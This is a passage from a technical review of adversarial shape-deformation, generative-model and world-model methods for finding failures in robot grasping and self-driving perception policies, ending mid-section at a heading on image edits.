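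Training on many objects would require many more CrashShapes, which are hard to produce with a search that takes hours per object. *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (Goel, 2026) introduces CrashGen, a diffusion model trained on the deformations that earlier searches found. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples over many small steps. CrashGen takes the point cloud of a new object and, in seconds, proposes a deformation that is likely to cause failure. The same Jacobian solve then turns the proposal into a mesh.

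CrashGen produced variants that caused failures in simulation for over 80 percent of the objects it had not been trained on. This suggests that failure patterns carry over between objects, such as particular changes around where a gripper closes. A simulator still has to confirm each failure, but it only has to test a few good proposals rather than guide a search.

Goel also used the variants as training data. Fine-tuning Contact-GraspNet on a mixture of original meshes and CrashGen variants, rather than on the original meshes alone, improved its grasping of held-out objects by up to 21 percent in simulation and up to 30 percent on a real robot. These results are much stronger evidence of robustness than the plug results, because the test objects were new.

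The comparison doesn't show whether the variants helped because they cause failures or because they add more shapes to the training data. Ordinary variety might have helped nearly as much. *ShapeGen* (2026) creates training examples with differently shaped objects of the same category, without searching for failures. In its four tasks, the extra shapes helped policies handle objects they had not seen in training. A policy trained only on the original demonstrations often dropped the kettle it was supposed to serve from. Testing whether searching for failures is worth the effort would require training one policy on CrashGen variants and another on the same number of random deformations.

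### Attacking the physics of a grasp

In *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019) deformed objects to look for similar shapes that are much harder for a gripper with two parallel jaws to grasp. They measured graspability with Dex-Net 1.0, which estimates how reliable a grasp is, so they didn't have to simulate whole rollouts.

Two of the three methods move vertices on opposite faces, where the jaws would press, one at random and the other systematically. The third uses a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new shapes. It represents a shape by the distance from each point in a grid to the nearest surface. The table shows how much each method reduced graspability.

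| Method | Intersecting cylinders | Intersecting prisms | Bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Systematic changes | 32% | 11% | 21% |
| Generative network | 22% | 36% | 17% |

Random changes did at least as well as systematic ones on all three kinds of object. This fits the later finding that random deformation accounts for most of the drop in Geometric Red-Teaming. The team also printed some of the objects. Most people can easily pick up these small, dice-like shapes, according to Futurism's *Hot Potato*.

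Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AdvGrasp*, criticise this earlier work for trying to make objects hard to grasp from every angle, which often leads to conspicuous and unrealistic deformations. They attack one particular grasp at a time by deforming the object O to minimise

LC(O) + λ₁ GS(O) + λ₂ Lap(O)

Lift capability (LC) is the weight the grasp can support per unit of squeezing force. A deformation can reduce it by shifting the object's centre of mass away from the fingers, so gravity twists the object harder.

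GS, the grasp stability, is the size of the smallest disturbance that could overcome the grasp. A disturbance combines a force with a torque. The combinations that the fingers can resist form a region around zero, and GS is the distance from zero to its nearest edge. Tilting the surface under a fingertip reduces GS, because friction holds the finger only if it pushes nearly straight into the surface. At the friction coefficient of 0.6 in these experiments, the finger slips if its push is more than about 31 degrees from perpendicular to the surface.

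Lap penalises vertices that stand out from their neighbours, which keeps the surface smooth. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 10,000 and 50.

The parameters are the positions of control points on a box around the object. Moving a control point moves the nearby part of the object. The program searches by simulated annealing: it makes a small random change and keeps it if it lowers the objective. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the objective, but less often as the search goes on. The search runs for five rounds, starting with a coarse grid of control points and halving the spacing between rounds.

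The researchers' benchmark, AdvGrasp-20, has 20 objects, including a banana, a cracker box and a toy aeroplane. Each object has ten grasps for a two-fingered gripper and five for a three-fingered one, all of which lift the original object in simulation. The table shows the averages over the 20 objects before and after deformation.

| Measure | Two fingers | Three fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Least force that lifts 1 kg | 19.8 → 26.1 N | 11.8 → 19.9 N |
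| Greatest mass the gripper can lift | 3.6 → 3.1 kg | 5.8 → 3.1 kg |
| Greatest outside force the grasp withstands | 32.8 → 21.6 N | 43.0 → 27.4 N |

On average, the deformations weaken the grasps. In a physical test with printed copies of two objects, weighted with lead to 1 kg, the gripper lifted the originals but dropped the deformed versions.

But the results for single objects are less consistent. With two fingers, six of the 20 deformed objects took less force to lift than the originals. The toy aeroplane needed 14.6 N instead of 29.2 N. The search had lowered a calculated score, but that score did not always match the results from the simulator, which also models how the object slips and turns. Geometric Red-Teaming avoids this problem by scoring every candidate with rollouts, but this makes it much slower.

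The two methods also differ in whether the grasp can change after the object is deformed. *AdvGrasp* keeps the grasp that a planner chose for the original object and tests whether it still holds on the new shape. This is relevant to a robot that works from a stored model of a part and doesn't detect small differences. In Geometric Red-Teaming, Contact-GraspNet observes the deformed object and can choose a new grasp. A policy that would grasp a deformed bottle in another place could therefore pass Geometric Red-Teaming and still do badly on *AdvGrasp*.

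### What deformation can't reach

The Jacobian method needs a watertight mesh, meaning one with no gaps in its surface, and its triangles must join up cleanly. Scans of real objects often have gaps or stray triangles, which someone has to repair first. The deformation also keeps the same triangles, so, like a template, it can't add or remove a mug's handle.

For grasping and plugging, the simulator uses an approximation of the deformed mesh, built by a program from convex pieces that each have no dents or holes. This keeps the physics stable, but it could blur a change of a millimetre or two in a narrow opening.

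The method relies mostly on anchors, smooth deformations and small steps to keep shapes plausible, and these make it likely that a deformed mug still looks like a mug. The vision-language model assesses whether similar objects exist only when it chooses the handle points, before the search has produced any shapes. No later step checks whether the finished object is one that somebody would make or use. Lopsidedness might be plausible in a bowl, which could be handmade, but probably not in a USB plug, which is mass-produced.

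The search also stays close to the shape it starts from. Ten iterations of small changes to an espresso cup produce other espresso cups, never a beer tankard. Searching from many different objects, as the grasping test did with its 22 YCB objects, covers a wider range of shapes, and CrashGen does this with much less computation. But each search still explores only shapes similar to one object, in the directions that its handle points allow.

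A tester could estimate a failure rate by putting a Gaussian prior on the displacements and running multi-level splitting, but the estimate would hold only for a made-up population of deformed mugs. A plug manufacturer can get a more realistic prior by measuring how much its plugs deviate from their design. But mugs in customers' kitchens differ mainly because they come from different designs, and measuring deviations from any single design captures little of that variation.

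## Can a generative model of shapes serve as the parameters?

Deforming an espresso cup never produces a beer tankard, and searching a collection can't test a handle opening that no collected mug has. A generative model could in principle avoid both limits. Trained on many real mugs, it turns a code z into a complete mug G(z). If one code gives a mug with a handle opening of 23 mm and another gives 26 mm, a code between them should give 24.5 mm, and a longer path through the latent space might lead from the espresso cup to the tankard.

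Gao sets out how such a model would fit into ordinary robustness testing. The risk of a test condition becomes r(x, G(z)), where x still contains the camera angle, the friction and so on. The failure rate is

P(r(X, G(Z)) ≥ r\*)

where X comes from its usual prior and Z usually from a Gaussian. Splitting can then vary z in the same way as a camera angle. A small step in z gives another valid code, the Gaussian has a simple density, and neighbouring codes usually give similar shapes. What remains uncertain is whether every code gives a mug that somebody could own.

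### Describing a car with five numbers

*ADV3D* (2023), from the self-driving company Waabi, applies the idea to cars, vans and pickup trucks. It tests driving systems that rely on LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, so the shape of other vehicles directly affects these systems.

The researchers first convert each vehicle model into a signed distance field, a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points that each store the distance to the nearest surface, with a minus sign if the point is inside the vehicle. The surface lies where the values pass through zero. Such grids often blend better than grids of full and empty voxels. For example, if two balls have the same centre and radii of 1 and 2, a point at distance d from the centre has the values d − 1 and d − 2. Their average is d − 1.5, which describes a ball with a radius of 1.5.

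Each grid contains a million numbers. Principal component analysis reduces them by finding the few directions in which the vehicles differ most. If Φ is a vehicle's grid, μ is the average grid and the columns of W are these directions, then

z = Wᵀ(Φ − μ) and Φ ≈ Wz + μ

The first formula compresses a vehicle into a code, and the second turns a code back into a grid, from which a standard program extracts a mesh. The researchers keep only three directions. More directions would capture finer detail, but that detail tends to be specific to individual vehicles, and blends of it look less realistic. Two more numbers scale the width and length by factors between 0.8 and 1.3, so the search varies five numbers. To keep the shapes realistic, each of the three code numbers must stay within the range it takes among the real vehicle models.

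### Searching in a driving simulator

For each recorded traffic scenario, the search replaces the closest vehicle ahead of the self-driving one. The simulator computes what the LiDAR would measure and passes it to the driving system. A score then adds up errors in detecting vehicles, errors in predicting their movements, and the discomfort of plans with strong sideways acceleration or jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) over the run.

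Bayesian optimisation chooses which shape to try next. Like the graph search by Wan and colleagues, it uses a statistical model, which here predicts a cost m(z), with uncertainty s(z), for every untested code. The next test uses the code with the highest m(z) + s(z), so the search tries both codes near those that produced high costs and codes far from any tested so far. Each scenario gets 100 simulated runs, of which the first 11 only provide initial data.

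The researchers ran the search in two ways. In the closed-loop search, the driving system's decisions move its vehicle and so change what the LiDAR measures next. In the open-loop search, the vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the system decides. They then tested both sets of shapes in closed loop. The table shows averages over 100 highway scenarios for the first of two driving systems. Detection precision rises with the vehicles found and falls with false alarms.

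| Measure | Original vehicles | Shapes from open-loop search | Shapes from closed-loop search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection precision | 88.2% | 88.3% | 80.1% |
| Share of vehicles detected | 89.4% | 89.8% | 84.8% |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.194 m/s² | 0.207 m/s² | 0.265 m/s² |
| Jerk | 0.331 m/s³ | 0.337 m/s³ | 0.401 m/s³ |

Shapes from the open-loop search did almost no harm to the first driving system once the vehicle could react. The second system maps occupied space instead of detecting separate vehicles. Open-loop shapes did not reduce its perception score either, but they raised its jerk from 0.315 to 0.424 m/s³, nearly as much as the closed-loop shapes did (0.431).

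None of these figures measures collisions, which the researchers left out of both the cost and the evaluation. Even with the closed-loop shapes, the average sideways acceleration is less than 3 percent of gravity. Some individual cases were worse. In one, a tiny city car led the system to misjudge another vehicle behind it and brake hard.

### Comparison with a library of vehicles

The researchers also had a library of 746 vehicle models, so they could check whether the generated shapes were worse for the driving system than those models. They ran this check on a single scenario, one in which the generated shape had a strong effect.

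| Search | Runs | GPU-hours | Detection precision | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original vehicle) | – | 0.2 | 98.7% | 4.70 |
| Grid of codes | 243 | 47.8 | 52.7% | 5.98 |
| Random codes | 500 | 98.3 | 52.4% | 6.10 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 19.6 | 50.3% | 7.87 |
| Every vehicle in the library | 746 | 146.6 | 52.7% | 7.91 |

The library already contained a vehicle that was almost as harmful to detection as the worst generated shape and slightly more harmful to prediction. So in this scenario, the main benefit of the latent space was that the search needed about a seventh of the computation. The researchers did not try searching a graph over the 746 models, as Gao proposes, which might have saved much of that time too, and every failure would have involved a vehicle from the library.

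### Following the gradient

Five numbers are few enough for a search that learns only from the cost of each run. With hundreds of numbers, it helps to know in which direction the risk rises. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SHIFT3D*, describe a vehicle with 256 numbers. Their shape model is a neural network that takes a code and a location and returns the signed distance there. They insert a generated vehicle into a recorded LiDAR scene and calculate how the detector's score changes with each number in the code. Starting from the code z₀ of a known vehicle, they take 40 small steps to reduce

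L(z) + λ‖z − z₀‖²

The first term is high when the detector finds the vehicle, and the second penalises moving far from the original. Unlike Bayesian optimisation, this method needs access to the detector's internals.

For a coupé in 500 street scenes, the detector's score (its average detection rate over all possible confidence thresholds) fell from 0.755 to 0.466. Random changes of the same size to the code only reduced it to 0.716. The search therefore caused most of the drop, whereas in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* random deformations did. The altered vehicles remained hard to detect, with a score of 0.469, when the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to their codes. Noise of that size on each of 256 numbers has a total length of about 0.16, which is 80 percent of the distance the search had moved, rather than the roughly 5 percent the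 researchers report. The failures thus occupy a broad region of the latent space, which is good evidence of locality.

In a pilot study, fine-tuning the detector on the altered vehicles raised its score on such vehicles from 0.482 to 0.514, still far below its original 0.751 on normal ones.

### Training a latent space to predict difficulty

If a latent space is learned only from shapes, most of the numbers in its codes may describe features that don't affect the task. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) addresses this with DRAGEN, which generates difficult objects and trains a grasping policy on them. DRAGEN trains an encoder that turns shapes into codes, a decoder that turns codes back into shapes, and a third network, h, that predicts from an object's code how hard the object is for the current policy to grasp.

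The simulator supplies the examples that h learns from. For each object, it tries friction values between 0.10 and 0.55 to find the lowest at which the policy still succeeds. It rescales this value to a cost between 0 and 1, which gives the search a graded score. An object has a low cost if the arm can lift it even when it is slippery.

Training also limits how steeply the predicted cost can change:

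|h(z) − h(z′)| ≤ γ‖z − z′‖

This is a Lipschitz constraint with constant γ. To the extent that h predicts costs correctly, it prevents an easy mug and a very hard one from having neighbouring codes. Without it, a tiny step in the code could raise the predicted cost while hardly changing the mug. The encoder could meet the constraint trivially by spreading all the codes far apart, so another training term penalises large codes.

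Ren and Majumdar want a policy that works on any distribution of objects close to the training set. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose objects differ only in length, and three distributions are uniform over 0 to 1 m, 1 to 2 m and 2 to 3 m. The Wasserstein distance is 1 m between the first and second and 2 m between the first and third, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite for both pairs. A Wasserstein ball, which contains all distributions within a fixed distance of the training set, can include distributions with objects that the training set lacks.

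Searching the whole ball is impractical, so DRAGEN moves one code at a time:

1. Pretrain the policy on the original objects.
2. Measure the cost of every object and train the encoder, decoder and h.
3. Pick some objects. From each one's code z₀, climb the gradient of h(z) − λ‖z − z₀‖ until the predicted cost has risen by 20 percent of its range over all objects.
4. Decode the new codes into shapes, add these to the training set and retrain the policy.
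5. Go back to step 2, for 30 rounds in all.

If predicted costs range from 0.2 to 0.7, each must rise by 0.1 in step 3. With γ = 0.05, the code must then move at least 0.1/0.05 = 2 units, so the constraint rules out tiny steps. The results included mugs with smaller openings.

Ren and Majumdar trained the policy on 255 simulated objects and tested it on 205 others. The table shows results for the middle of three test settings, averaged over ten training runs.

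| Objects added to the training set | Grasp success on test objects |
|---|---|
| DRAGEN's objects | 87.7% |
| EGAD's evolved shapes | 83.1% |
| Random combinations of simple shapes | 81.4% |
| None | 74.8% |

DRAGEN's policies also did best on a real robot arm. Adding random or evolved shapes raises success by 7 to 8 points, so ordinary variety in shapes accounts for about half of the gain. The remaining 5 points over EGAD could come from the search or from the more realistic shapes.

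A second task separates these two explanations, though it uses images instead of objects. A controller has to swing a simulated pendulum upright using a camera that faces a handwritten digit. Averaged over seven digits, the score on digits from a different dataset was 0.73 with DRAGEN's images, 0.68 with images made by randomly changing the codes, and 0.67 with no extra images. Searching without the Lipschitz constraint gave 0.66, no better than using no extra images.

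### Finding the generator's mistakes

Gao objects to using generative models for testing because an implausible failure in a test leads to a wrong conclusion about the policy, whereas an implausible object in a training set may only waste some computation. A generator whose pictures nearly always look authentic can still produce a bad one occasionally. Because a failure search looks for the conditions in which the system does badly, the generator would have to make almost no mistakes to be useful.

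Suppose 1 percent of generated mugs are implausible and the arm drops half of those, while it drops only one in 10,000 plausible mugs. The measured failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.51 percent. That is 51 times the true rate, and 98 percent of the failures involve implausible mugs. The problem grows as the policy gets better at handling plausible mugs, because they then account for a smaller share of its failures.

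Gao tested the objection on the same digit classifier as in the graph search. The generator came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which it produces images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator also received the digit to draw, which served as the correct label. Gao then used splitting to search the generator's codes together with the pixel disturbances. Almost all the failures found were unrealistic.

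A stronger version weighted each image by the discriminator's score, so the search favoured images that looked real. This roughly doubled the computation. Gao picked 20 of the resulting failure images at random and asked 34 people to label each one "real", "fake" or "unknown". Between a third and a half of the 680 answers were "real". The estimated failure rates were still many times higher than those for the collection of real digits.

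The direction of the result is convincing, but its size is hard to interpret. All 680 answers concern generated images, so it is unclear how often people would have called a real but badly written digit fake. The failure rates also aren't quite comparable, because Gao's collection contained only digits that the classifier got right without any disturbance, whereas the generator could also produce genuine-looking digits that the classifier got wrong. Some of the excess might therefore be real risk that the collection excluded. The experiment used small images of digits made by a GAN from 2021, so it doesn't show how often a current generative model of mugs would go wrong.

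### Why there are shapes in between

More training data can't remove every bad shape, because some follow from the way these models work. Suppose a beaker and a mug are identical except for the mug's handle, which is 1 cm thick and bows out until its centre line is 2.5 cm from the wall. At that farthest point on the centre line, the signed distance is −0.5 cm for the mug and +2.5 cm for the beaker. If the two grids of signed distances are blended in steps, from all beaker to all mug, the point becomes solid only when w × (−0.5) + (1 − w) × 2.5 falls below zero, where w is the mug's share. This happens once w passes 5/6, so for the first five sixths of the path the handle is two stubs with a gap between them.

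A more sophisticated model might shorten this stretch but could not eliminate it. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) explains why. The codes form a connected space, meaning that a path joins any two codes, and a continuous function maps a connected space to a connected space. If the real shapes fall into separate groups, the model has to produce shapes between the groups or leave some groups out.

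Their simplest example has real data at only two values, −2 and +2, and codes spread evenly between −1 and 1. A continuous generator that produces both values must also produce every value in between. If its output can change by at most L per unit of code, the in-between values occupy a length of at least 4/L in the code interval. That interval has length 2, so at least a fraction 2/L of the outputs match no real data. With L = 100, that is at least 2 percent.

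Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, prove a similar limit for Gaussian codes with any number of dimensions. If the real data form two equally common groups separated by a distance D, and the generator produces both equally often, its precision α (the share of its outputs that could be real) satisfies

α + (D / (√(2π) L)) × exp(−[Φ⁻¹(α/2)]² / 2) ≤ 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For small D/L, the limit is close to 1 − 0.4 D/L. If the generator can cross the gap within a hundredth of a unit of code, up to 99.6 percent of its outputs can be realistic. That is excellent for making pictures, but 4 bad shapes in 1,000 would swamp a failure rate of one in a million.

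Reducing the bad shapes to one in a million requires L to be about 400,000 times D. A step of less than three millionths of a unit near the boundary could then turn a beaker into a mug, so locality would fail there. The limit also gets stricter with more groups, and Tanielian and colleagues show that precision falls towards zero as the number of groups grows if the same generator has to cover them all.

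This may explain why the method looks better for cars than it would for mugs. Estates and hatchbacks fill much of the range between saloons and vans, but no mug is made with a gap in its handle. A tester could train separate models for beakers, one-handled mugs and two-handled cups, search each one, and combine the failure rates according to how common each group is. Khayatkhoei and colleagues propose a version with several generators that learns from the data how often to use each. The approach still relies on each group being connected, and even a model of one-handled mugs may have gaps.

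### What bounds and realism checks can catch

The bounds in *ADV3D* exclude extreme codes, but a blend of two real vehicles always lies inside them, so bounds of this kind would not exclude the mug with a broken handle. They also limit each number separately, which allows combinations that no real vehicle has. If the real codes filled a ball that just fits inside the three-dimensional box, 48 percent of the box would lie outside the ball. With ten numbers instead of three, 99.7 percent would lie outside. The width and length factors are also independent, so the search can make a vehicle 30 percent wider and 20 percent shorter at once. One of the failures it found was an unusually short, wide truck.

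To check realism, the researchers compared the distribution of points on the generated and real vehicles, seen from above. In the scenario from the library comparison, the generated vehicle scored 0.175, where 0 is a perfect match. Moving mesh vertices directly did comparable harm only when the vertices could move up to 1 m, and the resulting vehicle scored 0.796. The latent space did clearly better on this measure, but a view from above hardly shows a car's wheels, and the researchers acknowledge that the search sometimes ended at shapes with visible defects, such as oblong wheels.

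Another option is to reject codes where the generator's output changes very quickly, since this is often where it crosses from one group of shapes to another. Tanielian and colleagues found that this improves existing generators without retraining them, and *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (Luzi, 2020) proves that cutting away part of the latent space can reduce a generator's error. But rejecting codes can leave disconnected regions, so a random walk would need occasional jumps between them, as it does on a graph.

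Any automatic check also has to be extremely reliable. In the earlier example with 1 percent implausible mugs, a filter that removes 99 percent of those would leave about one implausible mug in 10,000. If the arm drops half of these, they add 50 failures per million, which is negligible beside a true failure rate of 1 percent but 50 times a true rate of one in a million. A strict filter may also remove real but unusual mugs, such as one shaped like a cat's head. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which generates simulated industrial tasks, raises the related concern that repeated checking and revision may favour objects that are easy to verify and so reduce variety, but it does not yet measure this effect.

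Failure search can avoid this problem more simply, because it doesn't need a correct probability. It can use the generated shape as a hint about which real object to test. Chen and colleagues noticed that many of the vehicles their detector missed had a low chassis. They searched recorded driving data for real vehicles with codes close to those of the generated ones and tested the detector on them. A mug tester could similarly buy or print the closest real design. This approach no longer tests new shapes invented by the generator, but the generator still leads the search quickly to the right part of a collection.

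*ADV3D* and *SHIFT3D* don't give failure rates, because both search for bad cases without drawing vehicles from a stated distribution. Even a perfect generator with a Gaussian prior would only reproduce the mix of shapes in its training data. A library of 3D models reflects what designers chose to model, which may differ a lot from what customers have in their kitchens.

### Newer 3D generators

Current generators cover far more kinds of object than a model trained only on cars. TRELLIS, an open-source system, turns text or an image into a 3D model. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), its first stage produces a block of 8 × 16 × 16 × 16 numbers, which a decoder turns into a coarse shape on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels. The second stage adds detail and affects mainly the texture. The first-stage block contains 32,768 numbers, as many as a 32 × 32 × 32 voxel grid has cells, but the system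 has learned which settings of those numbers correspond to objects.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, search TRELLIS for objects that an image classifier mislabels. TRELLIS builds an object from noise in many steps. At each step, their method roughly estimates the finished object, renders it from random camera positions, and adjusts the numbers to make the classifier more likely to be wrong. Of the objects that the classifier labelled correctly without the attack, it mislabelled 92.2 percent with the attack. When the method skipped the rough estimate, the classifier mislabelled 45.1 percent.

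However, the classifier correctly identified only 21.5 percent of the objects that TRELLIS produced without any attack. A tester who treated generated objects as a fair sample would measure a failure rate of 78.5 percent before starting a search. Some of these errors could come from the classifier, but Hu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to 3D generation being immature. The failures also depend partly on the renderer. When they rendered attacked objects in another program with different lighting and materials, the classifier's accuracy rose from 7.7 to 20.0 percent.

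The experiment provides little evidence about geometry, because Hu and colleagues kept the first-stage shape fixed and changed only the second stage. They chose this because changes to texture and local detail were enough to fool the classifier. Other recent searches vary behaviour instead. For example, *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a guided generative model to make another vehicle drive dangerously in a closed-loop simulation, without altering its shape.

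Searching TRELLIS's first stage for mugs that a robot arm drops would test geometry directly, but a robot needs more from a shape than a classifier does. *InstructMesh* (2026) points out that 3D generators usually learn from images, so their objects can look realistic but lack features they need to function. Such defects may only appear when the object is simulated or 3D printed. A generated mug might look right in every picture but have a thin film across the handle opening, so the arm's finger would jam every time.

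## Can a factor be varied by words or image edits instead of numbers?

Many policies get information about an object's shape only from camera images. So a tester could take a photograph from the robot's camera and ask an image-editing model to add a laptop or turn the table blue, without needing a 3D model or numbers that describe the laptop.

Multi-level splitting needs a prior and a distance, though, and sentences have no natural version of either. "A taller mug," for example, doesn't specify how tall. A list of edits is therefore more like a fixed collection of test objects, except that you add to it by writing a sentence instead of buying or scanning an object.

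### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict how much a change will harm a policy without running the robot in the changed scene:

1. Take photographs from the robot's cameras at the start of ordinary attempts.
2. Describe the change in words, and have the image model Imagen 3 produce four edited versions of each photograph.
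3. Have a vision-language model pick the version that best matches the description, or reject all four.
4. Run the policy's network on the edited image and record its embedding, a list of numbers that the network computes on the way to choosing a movement.
5. Measure the average distance from this embedding to the nearest embeddings of ordinary training images.
6. Flag the image as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold τ.

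The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that are not anomalies. The researchers set τ so that this prediction is correct for ordinary scenes. Their policies succeed in about 65 percent of ordinary attempts, so with 100 ordinary photographs held out from training, τ would be the 66th smallest distance. If 80 of 100 photographs edited to show blue light have distances above τ, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20 percent. The method assumes that success falls as scenes become less familiar to the policy, and it doesn't check whether the flagged photographs come from failed attempts.

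The researchers tested this on an arm that grasps small objects from a mat. They chose twelve changes: three colours of light, three colours of mat, four added objects (two trash cans, a laptop and a candle), a person near the table, and a different table height. After making the predictions, they recreated each change in the lab and ran two policies at least 20 times each.

The rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points. Even a perfect prediction would differ from a rate measured in 20 attempts by up to about 9 points on average, so the 10-point error is about as small as this test could show. The 19-point error is about twice what noise would produce, although the researchers describe it as roughly within the noise too.

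Some of the correct predictions were not obvious. Changing the table height by a few centimetres reduced one policy's success from about 65 to 10 percent, whereas a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The predictions also helped with retraining. Retraining with about 100 new demonstrations from each of the three conditions predicted to be worst raised success by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under the other colours of light and mat.

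None of the twelve changes alters the shape of an object the arm has to grasp. The closest is table height, which a single number can already describe. To imitate a change in height, the researchers recoloured the mat and enlarged the table in the image, so some of the predicted drop may come from the colour.

This method would have trouble detecting small changes of shape. If an image 640 pixels wide shows 64 cm of table, making a mug's handle 1.5 mm narrower changes the image by one and a half pixels. The embedding would probably barely change, and the predicted success rate would stay the same even if the finger no longer fitted. A mug in a strange colour could cause the opposite error, because it looks unfamiliar but is no harder to lift. Sagar and colleagues point out more generally that unfamiliar scenes don't always cause failures, and that failures also happen in familiar ones.

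The robot has one camera overhead and one on its wrist, and Imagen edits their images separately. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that an added object doesn't have a consistent geometry in the two views.

### Generating the whole rollout

An edited photograph shows only the start of a robot's attempt. A video world model can generate the rest by predicting the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements. It replaces both the physics simulator and the renderer.

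In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind adapts the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. A test with a new object works like this:

1. An image model edits the overhead photograph to add, say, a pink brush. The tester changes the instruction from putting a banana in the bowl to putting the brush there.
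2. A version of Veo generates matching images for the other three cameras, which addresses the problem of inconsistent views.
3. The policy chooses its next movements from the four images and the instruction.
4. The world model generates the images that would follow. The policy responds to those, and the loop continues for 8 seconds.
5. A person watches the video and records a success or a failure.

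The team tried four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as background, a small plush toy as a distractor, a large plush toy, and a new object to pick up. The new objects were a toy elephant, a toy jeep, a brush, a teacup and a zipped pouch. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. In total, they compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real attempts, including tests in ordinary scenes.

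One of its measures is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Each policy is compared with the others that the predictions rank in the wrong order relative to it, and its score is the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these scores. If three policies have real success rates of 80, 60 and 50 percent and predicted rates of 50, 30 and 35 percent, the last two are in the wrong order and really differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. The predictions are also 15 to 30 points too low, but this does not affect the MMRV.

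The team also calculated the MMRV across kinds of change for its best policy, and got 0.06. The model correctly predicted that distractors would do the least harm, a new background more, and a new object the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. With only four points, unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7 percent of the time, so this is limited evidence. The predicted rates were lower than the real ones, so the system is more useful for ranking than for estimating a failure rate.

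Only the test with new objects requires the robot to handle a different shape. All the policies did badly on it, so they were hard to rank. In many of the best policy's failures, the robot went for a more familiar object, such as the banana instead of the brush. This weakness is in recognising objects rather than gripping them. A brush also differs from a banana in colour, material and name, so the test can't isolate the effect of shape.

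Generated scenes have a clear advantage when a real test would be dangerous. In one scene, the robot has to quickly grab a red block next to a person's hand, and the generated videos showed the gripper touching the hand. In another, the robot has to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, and the videos showed the laptop closing on the scissors. The real robot did the same when the team repeated both scenes with props.

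### Ranking policies and finding failures

World models have become better at ranking policies since then. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies in 90 sessions each. The second test is easier because the world model receives the movements from the real session, so the policy doesn't have to respond to generated images. This method also can't predict what a policy would do in an edited scene.

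Even a high correlation leaves large errors in the failure rate. The line that best fits *ProWorld*'s results is

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 points

For a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time, the line gives 19 percent. Before the researchers added videos of failures to the training data, it gave 26 percent. If the line also holds at high success rates, a policy that never fails would get a predicted success rate of about 93 percent. The test could not then distinguish a policy that fails once in a thousand attempts from one that fails once in a million.

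*DreamTrue* (2026) traces part of the overestimate to failed grasps, which earlier world models often showed as successes. Its training method reduces the average error in success rates, measured against a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

A failure search also needs the world model to predict correctly how a change of scene affects a policy's success. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests this with pairs of scenes in which a policy succeeds much less often in one scene than in the other, as measured in a reference simulator. In 95.2 percent of cases, the world models understated the change in success rate. This is compatible with the high correlations, which come mostly from comparing different policies. A failure search compares scenes for a fixed policy, so it will miss failures if the model understates the differences between scenes.

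### Appearance and contact

The difficulty is greatest when an object's shape changes. Deforming a mesh changes both the object's appearance and its contact with the gripper, whereas an image edit changes only the appearance, so the world model has to infer the contact from pixels. If the edited handle is slightly too narrow, the model has to predict from a difference of one or two pixels that the finger will jam. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that small errors in geometry or force can change the outcome of a grasp or an insertion. Another survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), notes that a generated hand can reach the right object with the wrong grasp or friction.

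Experiments show that world models simulate contact poorly. *WorldSimProbe* (2026) tests whether they generate contact where there should be none. The average score was 75.0 when the scene contained extra objects that should have stayed still, but 38.6 when the images suggested contact that the robot's commands couldn't have produced. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes some failures in which the object falls apart or changes shape after the robot touches it. In the Veo simulator, a new object once appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

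If a mug's shape changes during a rollout, the rollout can't test the effect of the original shape. The model might also make a difficult mug easier to grasp, for instance by letting the finger pass through a handle that is too narrow. A person scoring the video who didn't notice would record a success.

A convincing video is therefore not good evidence of a correct outcome. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven video world models on eight real manipulation tasks. People scored each generated rollout from 0 to 3. A rollout with the right outcome got at least 2, even if objects looked distorted, and one with the wrong outcome got at most 1, however good it looked. The researchers found that a model's reliability depended mainly on how faithfully it followed the robot's actions over a long rollout, and less on how realistic its video looked in the short term.

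Automatic scoring also introduces errors. *RoboWorld* uses a vision-language model to judge the videos, and in some examples GPT-4o recorded a success or near success even though the scene had hardly changed.

### Which factors suit image edits

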